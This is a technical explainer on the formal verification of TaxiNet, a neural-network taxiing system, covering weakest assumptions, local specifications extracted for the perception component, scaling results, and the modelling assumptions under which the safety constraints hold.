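Each guess has more states than the one before. If the weakest assumption has $n$ states, L\* makes at most $n - 1$ wrong guesses before reaching it, so the procedure always terminates.

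The procedure can also stop before it reaches the weakest assumption. On the toy system of Input and Output, where `in` and `out` must alternate, the first guess allowed `send` and `ack` at any time and was too weak. The second guess forbade an `ack` directly after a `send`, which is stricter than the weakest assumption. Input was safe under this guess and Output satisfied it, so the proof was complete. With a variant of Output that accepts several `send` events in a row, the procedure needed two more guesses and ended at the weakest assumption.

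On the K9 rover, the largest check that Cobleigh and colleagues needed covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for a direct check of the two components together. Their method took 8.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the direct check, because of the repeated guessing. It found a violation of a property that the 2002 paper had described in almost the same words but reported as satisfied, presumably on a different version of the model.

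Learning cannot stop early for perception networks, because deciding to stop requires model checking $M_2$, which is infeasible for a camera and a network. Cobleigh and colleagues mention a way to learn the weakest assumption without $M_2$, by testing each guess with a set of sequences designed to expose any difference from the target. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the direct construction for TaxiNet and left incremental techniques for later, in case the models become too large for it.

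### Size and running time

The direct construction was tested for how well it scales to finer models by increasing the number of position intervals while keeping three headings. The parameter MaxCTE is the highest position code, so there are MaxCTE + 1 intervals. The results are for $A_w^{Est}$, computed with LTSA on a MacBook Air.

| MaxCTE | Possible estimates | Assumption states | $M_1$ states | Time (seconds) |
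|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 99 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 261 | 0.126 |
| 6 | 21 | 19 | 495 | 0.098 |
| 14 | 45 | 43 | 2,151 | 0.143 |
| 30 | 93 | 91 | 8,919 | 0.397 |
| 50 | 153 | 151 | 23,859 | 2.919 |
| 100 | 303 | 301 | 92,709 | 81.529 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that the size of the assumption seems to be linear in the size of the interface alphabet for this problem. The relation is in fact exact. With $n = \mathrm{MaxCTE} + 1$ position intervals, the assumption has $3n - 2$ states in every row:

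$$3 \cdot 3 - 2 = 7, \quad 3 \cdot 5 - 2 = 13, \quad 3 \cdot 7 - 2 = 19, \quad 3 \cdot 15 - 2 = 43,$$
$$3 \cdot 31 - 2 = 91, \quad 3 \cdot 51 - 2 = 151, \quad 3 \cdot 101 - 2 = 301.$$

Two of the $3n$ combinations of position and heading are unreachable: the leftmost interval with the aircraft pointing right, and the rightmost interval with it pointing left. The assumption again has one state for each reachable actual combination.

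The size of $M_1$ follows from the same count. Each reachable actual adds $3n$ states for the estimates and five other states, so $M_1$ has $(3n-2)(3n+5) + 1$ states, which matches all seven rows. The number of states grows with the square of $n$ because the model pairs every actual with every estimate.

The assumptions' small size makes them easier to run as monitors, but it depends on the deterministic dynamics. Determinisation builds sets of states, so in the worst case it produces a number of states exponential in the size of its input. Giannakopoulou and colleagues identified this step as the bottleneck in 2002, although in their rover models almost all non-determinism disappeared once they had propagated the error. In TaxiNet, a history of estimates always leads to a single actual state, so large sets never arise. They could arise in a model with gusts or an uncertain starting position,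 but the published results do not include one.

Computation time also grows faster than the model. Between the last two rows, $M_1$ becomes about four times as large and the computation takes 28 times as long. The finest setting still used only 132 megabytes of memory, but the experiment refined only one of the two quantities. If heading were also divided into 101 intervals, there would be 10,201 possible estimates, and if nearly all the actuals were reachable, $M_1$ would have about 100 million states.

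The state counts are consistent with dynamics in which a turn always shifts the aircraft by one interval. With equal intervals, that shift is 5.3 metres at the coarsest setting and 16 centimetres at the finest. The finer models therefore describe a different movement, not the same movement more accurately, and the table measures only the computation required.

For models that grow too large, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping network outputs according to the logic of the controller. TaxiNet's controller has only three commands, so three groups of estimates are enough to determine what the aircraft does. Each actual would then need eight states instead of $3n + 5$. At the finest setting, $M_1$ would shrink from 92,709 states to $8 \times 301 + 1 = 2{,}409$, without changing the movements that each estimate causes.

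## How are constraints for single states extracted?

The weakest assumption constrains whole sequences, so whether it allows the estimate `[1][0]` at a given step depends on the actuals and estimates before that step. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore add a second algorithm, which turns the automaton into *local specifications*. Each has the form "if the actual is $a$, the estimate must lie in this set", regardless of earlier steps. The set is called the *permitted set* for $a$. The TaxiNet automaton yields six local specifications.

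*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also uses constraints of the same form, called "perception contracts", which map each true state to a set of allowed outputs.

### Why drop the history

Test data for a perception network often consist of single labelled images in no particular order, so they contain no sequences to run through an automaton. In the companion study of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the test images for each state as independent samples of what the camera might see there. Watson and colleagues likewise assume a separate collection of sensor readings for each pair of a state and an environmental condition.

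Simulators do produce images in sequence. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose testing a network on these sequences by checking whether its successive estimates form a trace of $A_w^{Est}$, the assumption over estimates alone. The test works if the network itself steered the simulated aircraft, but it can give badly wrong results on a recording.

Suppose a pilot holds the aircraft on the centre line, so that every image shows `[1][0]`, and the network outputs `[0][0]` for one image and `[1][0]` for all the others. $A_w^{Est}$ tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, and after `[0][0]` its state represents an aircraft right of centre and pointing right. That state forbids `[1][0]`, so the network fails the test on an image it classified correctly.

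Adding the actuals to the alphabet doesn't fix this. In the model, an aircraft that has just turned right from the centre line cannot still be in `[1][0]`. The recorded actual of `[1][0]` therefore sends the automaton to its sink, where it accepts every later estimate, however dangerous. A local specification avoids both problems because it compares each estimate only with the actual for the same image.

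The other reason is that engineers have to read the requirements. They can read an automaton with seven states, but not one with 301, as in the finest TaxiNet model. They can put a sentence such as "when the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the network may output any of these three states" directly into a requirements document. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using the local specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

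### The extraction algorithm

The algorithm starts from $A_{err}$, the automaton that determinisation produces. The finished assumption would be no use as input, because it no longer contains the error state, and the arrows into that state carry the information. With $\delta$ for the set of arrows, $s$ for the actual and $s_{est}$ for the estimate, the procedure is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Phi := \emptyset\\
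&\text{for each state } q \text{ with an arrow to the error state:}\\
&\qquad E := \{e \mid (q, e, \mathit{err}) \in \delta\}\\
&\qquad E' := \mathit{Est} \setminus E\\
&\qquad \text{for each arrow } (q', a, q) \in \delta:\\
&\qquad\qquad \text{add } (s = a) \Rightarrow (s_{est} \in E') \text{ to } \Phi
\end{aligned}
$$

For each state $q$ from which some event leads directly to the error, the algorithm collects those events in $E$. The remaining estimates form the permitted set $E'$. The algorithm then attaches $E'$ to the actual on each arrow that enters $q$. The result, $\Phi$, is the list of local specifications.

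This only makes sense if the arrows into the error state carry estimates and the arrows into $q$ carry actuals. The backward propagation over actuals guarantees the first condition. The second holds because actuals and estimates alternate, so if an estimate leaves $q$, an actual must have led there.

The same actual may lead to several states of the automaton, for example if the controller's reaction depends on earlier estimates. The algorithm then produces several constraints for that actual, and a safe estimate must satisfy all of them. There may be no estimate that does, in which case the constraints are useless as a requirement. TaxiNet's controller has no memory, and each actual leads to just one state.

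### The TaxiNet automaton, state by state

For the coarsest TaxiNet model, LTSA labels the 14 states of $A_{err}$ from Q0 to Q14, skipping Q2. The table covers the seven states in which the next event is an estimate. Its last three columns group the nine estimates by the command they trigger, and each entry gives the state those estimates lead to.

| State | Actual that leads to it | Estimates for "straight" | Estimates for "turn left" | Estimates for "turn right" |
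|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q0 | `[1][0]` | Q8 | Q9 | Q1 |
| Q3 | `[2][2]` | error | Q4 | error |
| Q5 | `[2][0]` | Q4 | Q6 | error |
| Q7 | `[1][1]` | Q9 | error | Q8 |
| Q10 | `[0][1]` | error | error | Q11 |
| Q12 | `[0][0]` | Q11 | error | Q13 |
| Q14 | `[1][2]` | Q1 | Q8 | error |

In the other seven states, the aircraft moves next, and each state has a single outgoing arrow. Q1 leads to Q3 by `act[2][2]`, Q4 to Q5 by `act[2][0]`, Q6 to Q7 by `act[1][1]`, Q8 to Q0 by `act[1][0]`, Q9 to Q10 by `act[0][1]`, Q11 to Q12 by `act[0][0]`, and Q13 to Q14 by `act[1][2]`.

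Six estimates lead from Q3 to the error. Removing them leaves `[1][2]`, `[2][0]` and `[2][2]`, the three that trigger a left turn. The only arrow into Q3 comes from Q1 and is labelled `act[2][2]`, so these three are the estimates permitted when the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right.

From Q5, only the three "turn right" estimates lead to the error, which leaves six allowed estimates for the actual `[2][0]`. Q7, Q10, Q12 and Q14 work in the same way. Q0 has no arrow to the error state, so the algorithm produces no constraint for `[1][0]`. Any estimate is therefore allowed when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight.

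The complete list follows.

| Actual | Permitted set | Forbidden command | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[2][2]` right of centre, pointing right | `[1][2]`, `[2][0]`, `[2][2]` | straight, right | Going straight takes the aircraft off the right-hand edge, and a further right turn takes its heading past 35 degrees |
| `[0][1]` left of centre, pointing left | `[0][0]`, `[0][1]`, `[1][1]` | straight, left | Going straight takes the aircraft off the left-hand edge, and a further left turn takes its heading past 35 degrees |
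| `[2][0]` right of centre, straight | `[0][2]`, `[1][0]`, `[2][1]`, `[1][2]`, `[2][0]`, `[2][2]` | right | A right turn takes the aircraft off the right-hand edge |
| `[0][0]` left of centre, straight | `[0][2]`, `[1][0]`, `[2][1]`, `[0][0]`, `[0][1]`, `[1][1]` | left | A left turn takes the aircraft off the left-hand edge |
| `[1][2]` centre, pointing right | `[0][2]`, `[1][0]`, `[2][1]`, `[1][2]`, `[2][0]`, `[2][2]` | right | A further right turn takes the heading past 35 degrees |
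| `[1][1]` centre, pointing left | `[0][2]`, `[1][0]`, `[2][1]`, `[0][0]`, `[0][1]`, `[1][1]` | left | A further left turn takes the heading past 35 degrees |

A reader could have worked this out by hand from the tables of the controller's commands and the aircraft's movements, because the model is tiny and every violation follows directly from the command that causes it. The algorithm becomes necessary when the controller has internal states, or when several hidden steps lie between an estimate and the violation.

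The list of constraints stays manageable in finer models. The companion study gives the rules for a model with five position intervals, and they follow the same pattern. An aircraft that points to one side must not turn further to that side, and one in an outermost interval must not move outward. An aircraft that points straight has no constraint between the outermost intervals. With $n$ position intervals, this gives two constraints for the straight heading and $n - 1$ for each of the others, so $2n$ in total. That is six for three intervals, ten for five, and 202 for the finest model if it keeps the same rules. For any $n$, the constraints use only the four permitted sets of commands that appear in the table.

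### One constraint in metres and degrees

TaxiNet outputs continuous values, so a constraint on intervals has to become a constraint on numbers before anyone can apply it to the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues translate the one for `[2][2]`. With $\mathit{cte}$ for the cross-track error in metres, $\mathit{he}$ for the heading error in degrees, and a star for the actual values, it is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
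&\mathit{cte}^* \in [2.7, 8) \;\wedge\; \mathit{he}^* \in (11.66, 35] \;\Rightarrow\\
&\qquad (\mathit{cte} \in [-2.7, 2.7] \wedge \mathit{he} \in (11.66, 35])\\
&\qquad \vee\; (\mathit{cte} \in [2.7, 8) \wedge \mathit{he} \in [-11.67, 11.66])\\
&\qquad \vee\; (\mathit{cte} \in [2.7, 8) \wedge \mathit{he} \in (11.66, 35])
\end{aligned}
$$

The last two lines combine into one condition, an estimate right of centre with any heading from 11.67 degrees left to 35 degrees right. Two of the printed position intervals include the value 2.7. The draft in NASA's archive, where Păsăreanu and colleagues define the intervals, assigns it to the centre.

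Suppose the aircraft is 3.5 metres right of the centre line and points 19 degrees to the right. If the network estimates a position of 3 metres and a heading of 11 degrees to the left, the heading is wrong by 30 degrees, but the constraint permits the estimate because it falls into `[2][0]`. If the network estimates 2.4 metres and 11.2 degrees to the right, it is off by 1.1 metres and 7.8 degrees, both smaller than TaxiNet's average errors on Boeing's test images (1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees). But the constraint forbids this estimate because it falls into `[1][0]`, which makes the controller go straight on.

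The constraint is only as precise as the model, which treats all positions between 2.7 and 8 metres as the same. Going straight from 3.5 metres therefore counts as leaving the taxiway, just as it does from 7.9 metres.

### Which wrong estimates the constraints allow

The constraints treat two estimates the same if they trigger the same command, so a wrong estimate is allowed whenever its command is safe in the aircraft's actual state. For an aircraft in `[2][0]`, right of centre and heading straight, the estimate `[0][2]` is allowed even though it has the wrong side of the taxiway and the wrong heading. The estimate `[1][1]` is closer in position, on the centre line, but is forbidden because it triggers a right turn.

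Seven actual values and nine estimates make 63 pairs, of which seven are correct and 56 are wrong. The table forbids 24 pairs: eight combinations of an actual value and a command lead to an error, and three estimates trigger each command. All 24 are wrong estimates, so the other 32 wrong pairs are allowed. These figures count each kind of mistake once, although a real network makes some kinds far more often than others.

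Pasareanu remarks in her slides that the assumption restricts only incorrect behaviour of the network. This reflects well on TaxiNet's controller, but the method does not guarantee it. If the controller turned right on the estimate `[2][2]`, the algorithm would remove that estimate from the permitted set for `[2][2]`, and a network that correctly reported `[2][2]` would violate its specification. A permitted set that lacks the correct estimate is therefore a sign of a faulty controller. Checking for this covers all seven actual states, whereas the test with perfect perception visited only `[1][0]`.

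The constraints also identify which of several mistakes is at fault. Wrongly estimating `[0][0]` on the centre line and then `[1][0]` in `[2][2]` is enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. The table allows the first mistake and forbids the second, although the first moved the aircraft from a state where every estimate is safe to one where only three are.

"Permitted" therefore means only that the next movement breaks neither safety property. If an aircraft is in `[2][0]` and its network estimates `[1][0]` at every step, it continues straight, between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the centre line, and never returns to the centre. All of these estimates are wrong, but they satisfy the specification because Boeing's two properties don't require the aircraft to return. An engineer who wants that could add a property such as "the aircraft is never off-centre for more than five steps in a row",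 which is also a safety property, and derive stricter constraints from it.

### Why the local specifications are sufficient

The following theorem connects the six constraints to the safety of the aircraft. If the perception part $M_2$ satisfies every local specification in $\Phi$, then it satisfies the weakest assumption over the full interface:

$$M_2 \models \Phi \;\Rightarrow\; \langle \mathit{true}, M_2, A_w^{\Sigma_I} \rangle.$$

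By the assume-guarantee rule, the whole system is then safe.

Păsăreanu and colleagues sketch a proof by contradiction. Suppose $M_2$ satisfies all the local specifications but violates the assumption. Then it has a trace that leads $A_{err}$ to the error state, and we can cut this trace off at the event $e$ that first reaches that state. Let $q$ be the state just before $e$. The event $e$ must be an estimate, because after backward propagation no actual leads directly to the error state.

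Because actuals and estimates alternate, the event before $e$ was an actual, $a$, whose arrow leads into $q$. The algorithm found this arrow and added the constraint that the estimate must lie in $E'$ if the actual is $a$. But $e$ leads from $q$ to the error, so the algorithm had put it into $E$ and left it out of $E'$. So the perception part reported a forbidden estimate for the actual $a$, which contradicts the supposition.

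The sketch does not cover the case where $e$ is the first event of the trace. No actual precedes $e$ in that case, and there may be no constraint that covers it. This does not affect TaxiNet, because no estimate leads from its initial state to the error. For a model that starts close to an edge, the argument would also need a constraint for the starting state.

For TaxiNet, the theorem can also be explained directly. From each of the seven actuals, every permitted estimate triggers a command that either moves the aircraft to another of the seven or leaves it where it is. Since the aircraft starts in one of the seven, it stays among them as long as every estimate is permitted. The guarantee therefore covers taxi runs of any length, even though each constraint concerns a single step.

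The premise that the network satisfies the constraint for `[2][2]` is demanding, because the network's estimate must lie in the permitted set for every image the camera could take in that state, in any light or weather. Since a formal proof may not be feasible here either, Păsăreanu and colleagues recommend using the constraints for testing and training.

### Why the converse fails

A perception part can satisfy the weakest assumption and still violate the local specifications. For example, the network that always outputs `[0][2]`, and so keeps the aircraft on the centre line, satisfies the assumption but violates the constraints for `[2][2]` and `[0][1]`. It would output `[0][2]` even for an image taken right of centre and pointing right, where that estimate is forbidden.

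The weakest assumption allows this because the aircraft can't reach `[2][2]` when this network controls it. A sequence in which `act[2][2]` follows `est[0][2]` from the starting state therefore ends in the sink, where any estimate is allowed. The local specification doesn't depend on how the aircraft reached its position, so it still applies to the image.

A less contrived network could have the same property. It might be accurate except that it sometimes reports `[0][0]` when the aircraft is on the centre line, and gives absurd answers whenever the aircraft is left of centre. Its mistakes on the centre line send the aircraft to the right, and correct estimates then bring it back through `[2][0]` and `[1][1]` to `[1][0]`. The aircraft never visits `[0][1]` or `[0][0]`, so the network can break the constraints for both without consequence in the model. For TaxiNet, the weakest assumption requires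 a network to satisfy the constraints only in states that its own estimates can steer the aircraft into.

Local specifications are stricter than the weakest assumption because they ignore the history. Violating a local specification therefore does not prove the system unsafe, whereas violating the weakest assumption does.

Without history, there is no single least restrictive set of constraints. For example, a different rule for TaxiNet requires the estimate to trigger "straight" in `[1][0]` and allows any estimate in every other state. This rule also keeps the aircraft safe in the model, since the aircraft never leaves `[1][0]`. It allows 57 of the 63 pairs, compared with 39 for the six local specifications, but it is stricter on the centre line, so neither set of constraints includes the other. Still, the extracted constraints cannot be safely loosened unless they are tightened elsewhere.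 Permitted estimates can steer the aircraft into all seven states, so permitting any forbidden estimate, and changing nothing else, would open a path to the error.

An engineer should nevertheless prefer the six constraints to the rule with 57 pairs. Suppose a gust pushes the aircraft from `[1][0]` to `[2][2]` between two steps, a transition the model does not include. A network that satisfies all six constraints reports one of the three safe estimates there, and the aircraft turns back. The rule with 57 pairs does not restrict the estimate at `[2][2]`, so a network that satisfies only that rule may send the aircraft straight off the taxiway.

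## What must be true of the system for the constraints to be valid?

The guarantee behind the six constraints concerns an automaton, and an aircraft is not an automaton. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed how researchers bridge this gap for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. They write the step from model to reality as

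$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G).$$

Here $m$ is the model, $x$ is the material behind it (such as training data), and $\hat{G}$ is the guarantee that holds in the model. The real system is $w$, its surroundings are $e$, and $G$ is the guarantee about $w$ and $e$. The assumptions $A$ concern all four together, written $u = (w, e, m, x)$.

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers. For each, they recorded a falsifiable statement, the guarantee that depends on it, and what happens if it fails. The table applies their categories to TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the first two assumptions and adopt the last without proof. The other three don't appear in their paper but follow from the published algorithm, as do all the counterexamples below.

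| Assumption | Category | In the paper? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuals and estimates alternate | timing | stated | A network can satisfy every constraint and still steer the aircraft off the taxiway |
| Only estimates lead directly to the error state, and the network only reads actuals | system abstraction | stated | The assumption forbids events that the network cannot prevent |
| Every reachable state has a safe estimate | system abstraction | not stated | The constraint for that state reads "false" |
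| The actual determines the state of $M_1$ | system abstraction | not stated | Constraints for one actual can contradict each other |
| An actual precedes the first estimate | initial state | not stated | The first step may have no constraint |
| The automaton includes every movement of the real aircraft | model validity | adopted | The proof does not carry over to the aircraft |

### Late and missing frames

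Păsăreanu and colleagues write that actuals and estimates alternate because of the nature of the system. Both of their proofs rely on this alternation, and so does the extraction algorithm when it treats the label on an arrow into a state as the actual.

In the model, the `turn` event enforces the alternation, so if the network outputs nothing, the aircraft stands still. A real aircraft keeps rolling.

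Suppose that processing takes one step, so the controller always receives the estimate for the previous image. The aircraft waits on the centre line, pointing straight (`[1][0]`), and the camera takes two images there. The network outputs `[0][0]` for the first, which is wrong, and `[1][0]` for the second, which is correct. The constraints permit both, because they permit every estimate in `[1][0]`. But the controller responds to the first estimate by turning the aircraft right, into `[2][2]`. When the second estimate arrives, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway, even though the network has satisfied its specification on every image.

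With the same delay, even a perfect network fails if the aircraft starts in `[0][0]`, left of centre and heading straight. The estimate `[0][0]` triggers a right turn, which takes the aircraft to `[1][2]`. The next estimate to arrive is `[0][0]` again, which triggers a second right turn and takes the heading past 35 degrees.

Lost frames cause a similar problem if the controller repeats its last command when no estimate arrives. In `[2][0]`, a correct estimate makes the controller turn left, which takes the aircraft to `[1][1]`. If the next frame is lost, the controller turns left again, which is a heading error.

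An engineer can repair this by modelling the loss in $M_1$, for example by letting the model skip an estimate but never two in a row. Two actuals can then occur consecutively, which the algorithm can handle because its backward propagation already follows actuals. The proofs do not require strict alternation, only that an actual comes directly before each estimate and that the perception part accepts every actual.

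Worked out by hand, the constraints for TaxiNet are strict. In `[1][0]`, they allow only the three estimates that trigger "straight", because two turns in the same direction from there cause a heading error. If the aircraft starts in any of the other six reachable actual states, exactly one command is safe. In `[2][0]` that command is "straight", although the correct estimate triggers a left turn. A network that is always right would violate this constraint, so the fault is in the controller, which repeats its turns blindly.

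Li and colleagues found few papers that state such conditions on sensing. As an example of one that does, they cite a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay on missing measurements, whose safety guarantee holds only if the losses follow a pattern that an automaton can describe. For example, the pattern may be that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. If $m = 2$ and $k = 1$, two measurements in a row are never missing.

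A network that runs faster than the controller produces two estimates in a row. The arrow into a state may then be labelled with an estimate, and the extraction algorithm would write a meaningless condition of the form "if the actual is `est[0][0]`". Modelling only the estimates on which the controller acts fixes this. Late frames need a larger fix, because $M_1$ has to store the estimate that has not yet arrived.

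### Events that the network cannot refuse

The algorithm moves errors back over actuals because the perception part only reads them. It does not move errors back over any other visible event. This is enough for TaxiNet, where the network receives only the actual from $M_1$.

Many state estimators also take the last command as an input and combine it with the new measurement. The commands are then part of the interface alphabet, so the algorithm no longer hides them. In `[2][2]`, the estimate `[1][0]` still makes the controller go straight, but the arrow into the error state is now labelled `cmd[0]` instead of `est[1][0]`. The published propagation follows only hidden steps and actuals, so it stops at that arrow. The assumption would permit the bad estimate and forbid the command that it causes. Propagating errors over every event that $M_1$ produces fixes this.

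The same problem arises in automatic controller design. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) treats design as a game on a graph between a system and its environment. It calls an assumption *implementable* if the environment can satisfy it from every position, whatever the system does. Its counterexample is an assumption that depends on a move only the system can make. The system can violate this assumption at will, and then counts as winning even though it has violated its own specification. An assumption has the same defect if it forbids the aircraft from leaving the taxiway but permits the estimate that sends it off.

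A perception component that can itself act, for example by applying the brakes, needs the opposite treatment. Braking is an event that the component controls, and errors should stop at that event as they stop at estimates.

### States without a safe estimate

Because propagation stops at estimates, the automaton can keep a state where all nine estimates are unsafe. The extraction algorithm then leaves the permitted set for that actual, $a$, empty and produces the constraint "if the actual is $a$, then false".

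A heavier aircraft might, unlike the published one, drift one more interval outward while a turn straightens it. In `[2][2]`, going straight or turning left would then take it off the taxiway, and turning right would take its heading past 35 degrees. The same holds on the other side, in `[0][1]`.

A check that assumes perfect perception finds no problem, because the aircraft then never leaves `[1][0]`. But one wrong estimate is enough to reach either of the two states from which an accident is unavoidable. The constraints for both of those states are "false", so even a perfect network would fail them on every image from there. The constraints also place no restriction on `[1][0]`, the last state in which the network could prevent the accident.

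Safety games deal with this by marking states as lost. Let $Q_1$ be the states in which $M_1$ moves next and $Q_2$ those in which the perception part must output an estimate. Starting from $L_0 = \{\mathit{err}\}$, the solver repeats

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{i+1} = L_i \;&\cup\; \{q \in Q_1 : \text{some move from } q \text{ leads into } L_i\}\\
&\cup\; \{q \in Q_2 : \text{every estimate from } q \text{ leads into } L_i\}
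\end{aligned}
$$

until nothing changes. The published algorithm applies only the rule for $Q_1$. The rule for $Q_2$ marks `[2][2]` and `[0][1]` as lost, and the rule for $Q_1$ then makes both turns from `[1][0]` forbidden.

| Actual | Permitted by the published algorithm | Permitted with the rule for $Q_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| `[1][0]` | every estimate | `[0][2]`, `[1][0]`, `[2][1]` |
| `[2][2]` | none | no constraint needed, since the aircraft never gets there |
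| `[0][1]` | none | no constraint needed, since the aircraft never gets there |

One constraint that is easy to satisfy now replaces two that no network can satisfy. If the initial state is lost, no network can keep the aircraft safe, and the engineers have to change the controller.

The additional rule doesn't change whether a network that always outputs something satisfies the assumption. Once such a network has steered the heavier aircraft into `[2][2]`, any estimate it outputs next causes an error, so it violates the assumption with or without the rule. But the published version allows the turn into `[2][2]` and is violated only at the next estimate, when it is too late for such a network to avoid the error. It has to allow the turn because the definition of the weakest assumption also covers perception components that stop producing output, and in the model the aircraft stops when there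 is no output.

The idea of forbidding individual environment moves predates its use for perception. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) defines a safety assumption as a set of edges in the game graph that the environment must never take. The aim is to keep the game in the region from which the two players can still meet the objective by cooperating.

Anand and colleagues require an assumption to be sufficient for the system to win, implementable by the environment, and permissive, meaning that it excludes no run that meets the objective. The published weakest assumption is sufficient and permissive, but it is not implementable for the heavier aircraft, because the perception part has no permitted move after `act[2][2]`. The rule for $Q_2$ makes the assumption implementable whenever the initial state is not lost.

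Anand and colleagues assume that the system cooperates, since its designers can choose its moves. An aircraft's designers can't choose the gusts in $M_1$, so the rule for $Q_1$ has to count a state as lost if even one possible gust leads to an error. In the published TaxiNet model, each estimate has exactly one outcome, so the two readings give the same result.

Their method also covers objectives that no safety property can express, such as "the aircraft always eventually returns to the centre line". An assumption for such an objective can require the environment to make one of a group of moves again and again. The more general objectives reduce to a standard form called a parity game, and the method computes the assumptions in time at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of positions in that game.

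### Controllers with memory

When a controller has memory, one actual value can lead to several states whose constraints contradict each other. The smallest example has one actual value, `a`, two estimates, `x` and `y`, and a controller with two modes.

| Mode | After `x` | After `y` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | switches to mode 2 | error |
| 2 | error | switches to mode 1 |

The system starts in mode 1, and `a` follows every safe estimate. The automaton $A_{err}$ therefore has two states in which an estimate comes next, and arrows labelled `a` lead into both. The algorithm produces

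$$(s = a) \Rightarrow (s_{est} \in \{x\}), \qquad (s = a) \Rightarrow (s_{est} \in \{y\}).$$

No estimate satisfies both. Yet a perception part that outputs `x`, `y`, `x`, `y` and so on satisfies the weakest assumption and never causes an error. The theorem that the local specifications are sufficient is still true, but it is useless here because no working perception part meets its premise.

TaxiNet's controller has no modes, but a one-step delay gives it memory, because $M_1$ must store the command triggered by the last estimate until the next estimate arrives and the command takes effect. Suppose the aircraft is in `[1][0]`. If a right turn is pending, the aircraft is about to enter `[2][2]`, so the new estimate must trigger a left turn. If a left turn is pending, it is about to enter `[0][1]`, so the new estimate must trigger a right turn. The original constraints allow any estimate on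 the centre line, but with the delay, no estimate there is permitted for both pending commands. The assumption is still easy to satisfy, for instance with a network that always outputs `[1][0]`.

The contradiction appears only if the rule for $Q_2$ is in place. Without it, the algorithm fails earlier. In `[2][2]` with "straight" pending, every new estimate comes too late, so the constraint for `[2][2]` is "false". The same happens for the other five actuals that have a forbidden command.

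An engineer can repair the constraints by adding the controller's memory to the actual state. For example, the constraint "If the aircraft is in `[1][0]` and a right turn is pending, the estimate must trigger a left turn" is satisfiable and still does not refer to earlier steps. But a network cannot determine which turn is pending from an image alone. The perception component would have to receive the pending command and predict where the aircraft will be when the estimate takes effect.

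Memory causes a worse problem when events outside the interface can change it. If a pilot can switch modes and the switch is not in the interface alphabet, determinisation merges both modes into one state. The assumption then permits only estimates that are safe in both modes, and there may be no such estimates. Adding the switch to the alphabet separates the modes again.

The perception part can have its own memory. Many verification methods treat it as a fixed map from a single observation to an estimate. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this and lists networks that use a series of images as future work. The two theorems behind the constraints do not need this restriction, since $M_2$ can be any component that accepts all actuals. Tests of a network with memory need care, because a single image does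 not determine its output.

### The first estimate

The extraction algorithm can miss a dangerous initial state. If no arrow enters that state, there is no actual to attach a constraint to, so the algorithm writes none.

TaxiNet avoids this because its initial state, `[1][0]`, is safe under every estimate. The automaton also re-enters that state whenever the aircraft returns to the centre line and points straight. If an aircraft instead joined the taxiway from a side road on the right, it would start in `[2][1]`, right of centre and pointing left. No movement in the model ends in that state, so no arrow enters it. A left turn from there takes the heading past 35 degrees.

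The algorithm still finds the other six constraints, because the aircraft can reach the other states later, but it finds none for `[2][1]`. In that state, a network that classifies the position correctly but misclassifies the heading as straight outputs `[2][0]`, which triggers a left turn. This network satisfies every constraint in the list but causes an error at the first step, which contradicts the theorem as printed.

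A small change to the code would fix this. The paper's text describes the initial state as `act[1][0]`, but its code uses a separate event, `start[1][0]`, which is not in the interface alphabet. If the code used an `act` event for the start instead, that event would precede the first estimate, and the algorithm would generate the missing constraint.

This would also help with the draft in NASA's archive, where Păsăreanu and colleagues allow a range of starting states. `start` is hidden there too, so determinisation merges all of these states into one. If the range contained both `[2][2]` and `[0][1]`, no first estimate would be permitted, although an accurate network could handle either start.

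Li and colleagues found that many published safety guarantees hold only from declared starting states. They recommend that authors report the set of starting states and test how the result depends on its size. TaxiNet's local specifications do well on this measure because they keep the modelled aircraft safe from any of the seven reachable actual states. Two further constraints, no left turn in `[2][1]` and no right turn in `[0][2]`, would extend the guarantee to all nine states.

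### Does the automaton cover the real aircraft?

All of the repairs so far concern the model's logic, and none of them helps if the real aircraft can move in a way that the automaton excludes. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume a discrete model of the aircraft's movement rather than deriving it from equations of motion. Such assumptions are common. Of the labels that Li and colleagues assigned to assumptions, 35.5% concerned the choice of abstraction and 14.3% the validity of the model, compared with 8.5% for sensing and perception together. They warn that the abstraction label may include some cases that belonged under narrower labels.

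An older line of work shows what a proof of coverage looks like. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, studied a robot that measures distances to obstacles with lasers and steers by a neural network. They built a finite automaton that stands in a *simulation relation* to the robot. Let $X_a$ be the robot's states and $\delta_a$ its movement, and let $X_b$ be the automaton's states and $\delta_b(x_b)$ the set of states that may follow $x_b$. A relation $R \subseteq X_a \times X_b$ is a simulation relation if

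1. every $x_a$ in $X_a$ has a partner $x_b$ with $(x_a, x_b) \in R$, and
2. whenever $(x_a, x_b) \in R$, there is an $x_b'$ in $\delta_b(x_b)$ with $(\delta_a(x_a), x_b') \in R$.

Applying the second condition repeatedly matches every path of the robot, however long, with a path of the automaton. If the automaton marks as unsafe every region that overlaps an obstacle, and has no path to an unsafe region, the robot never hits an obstacle.

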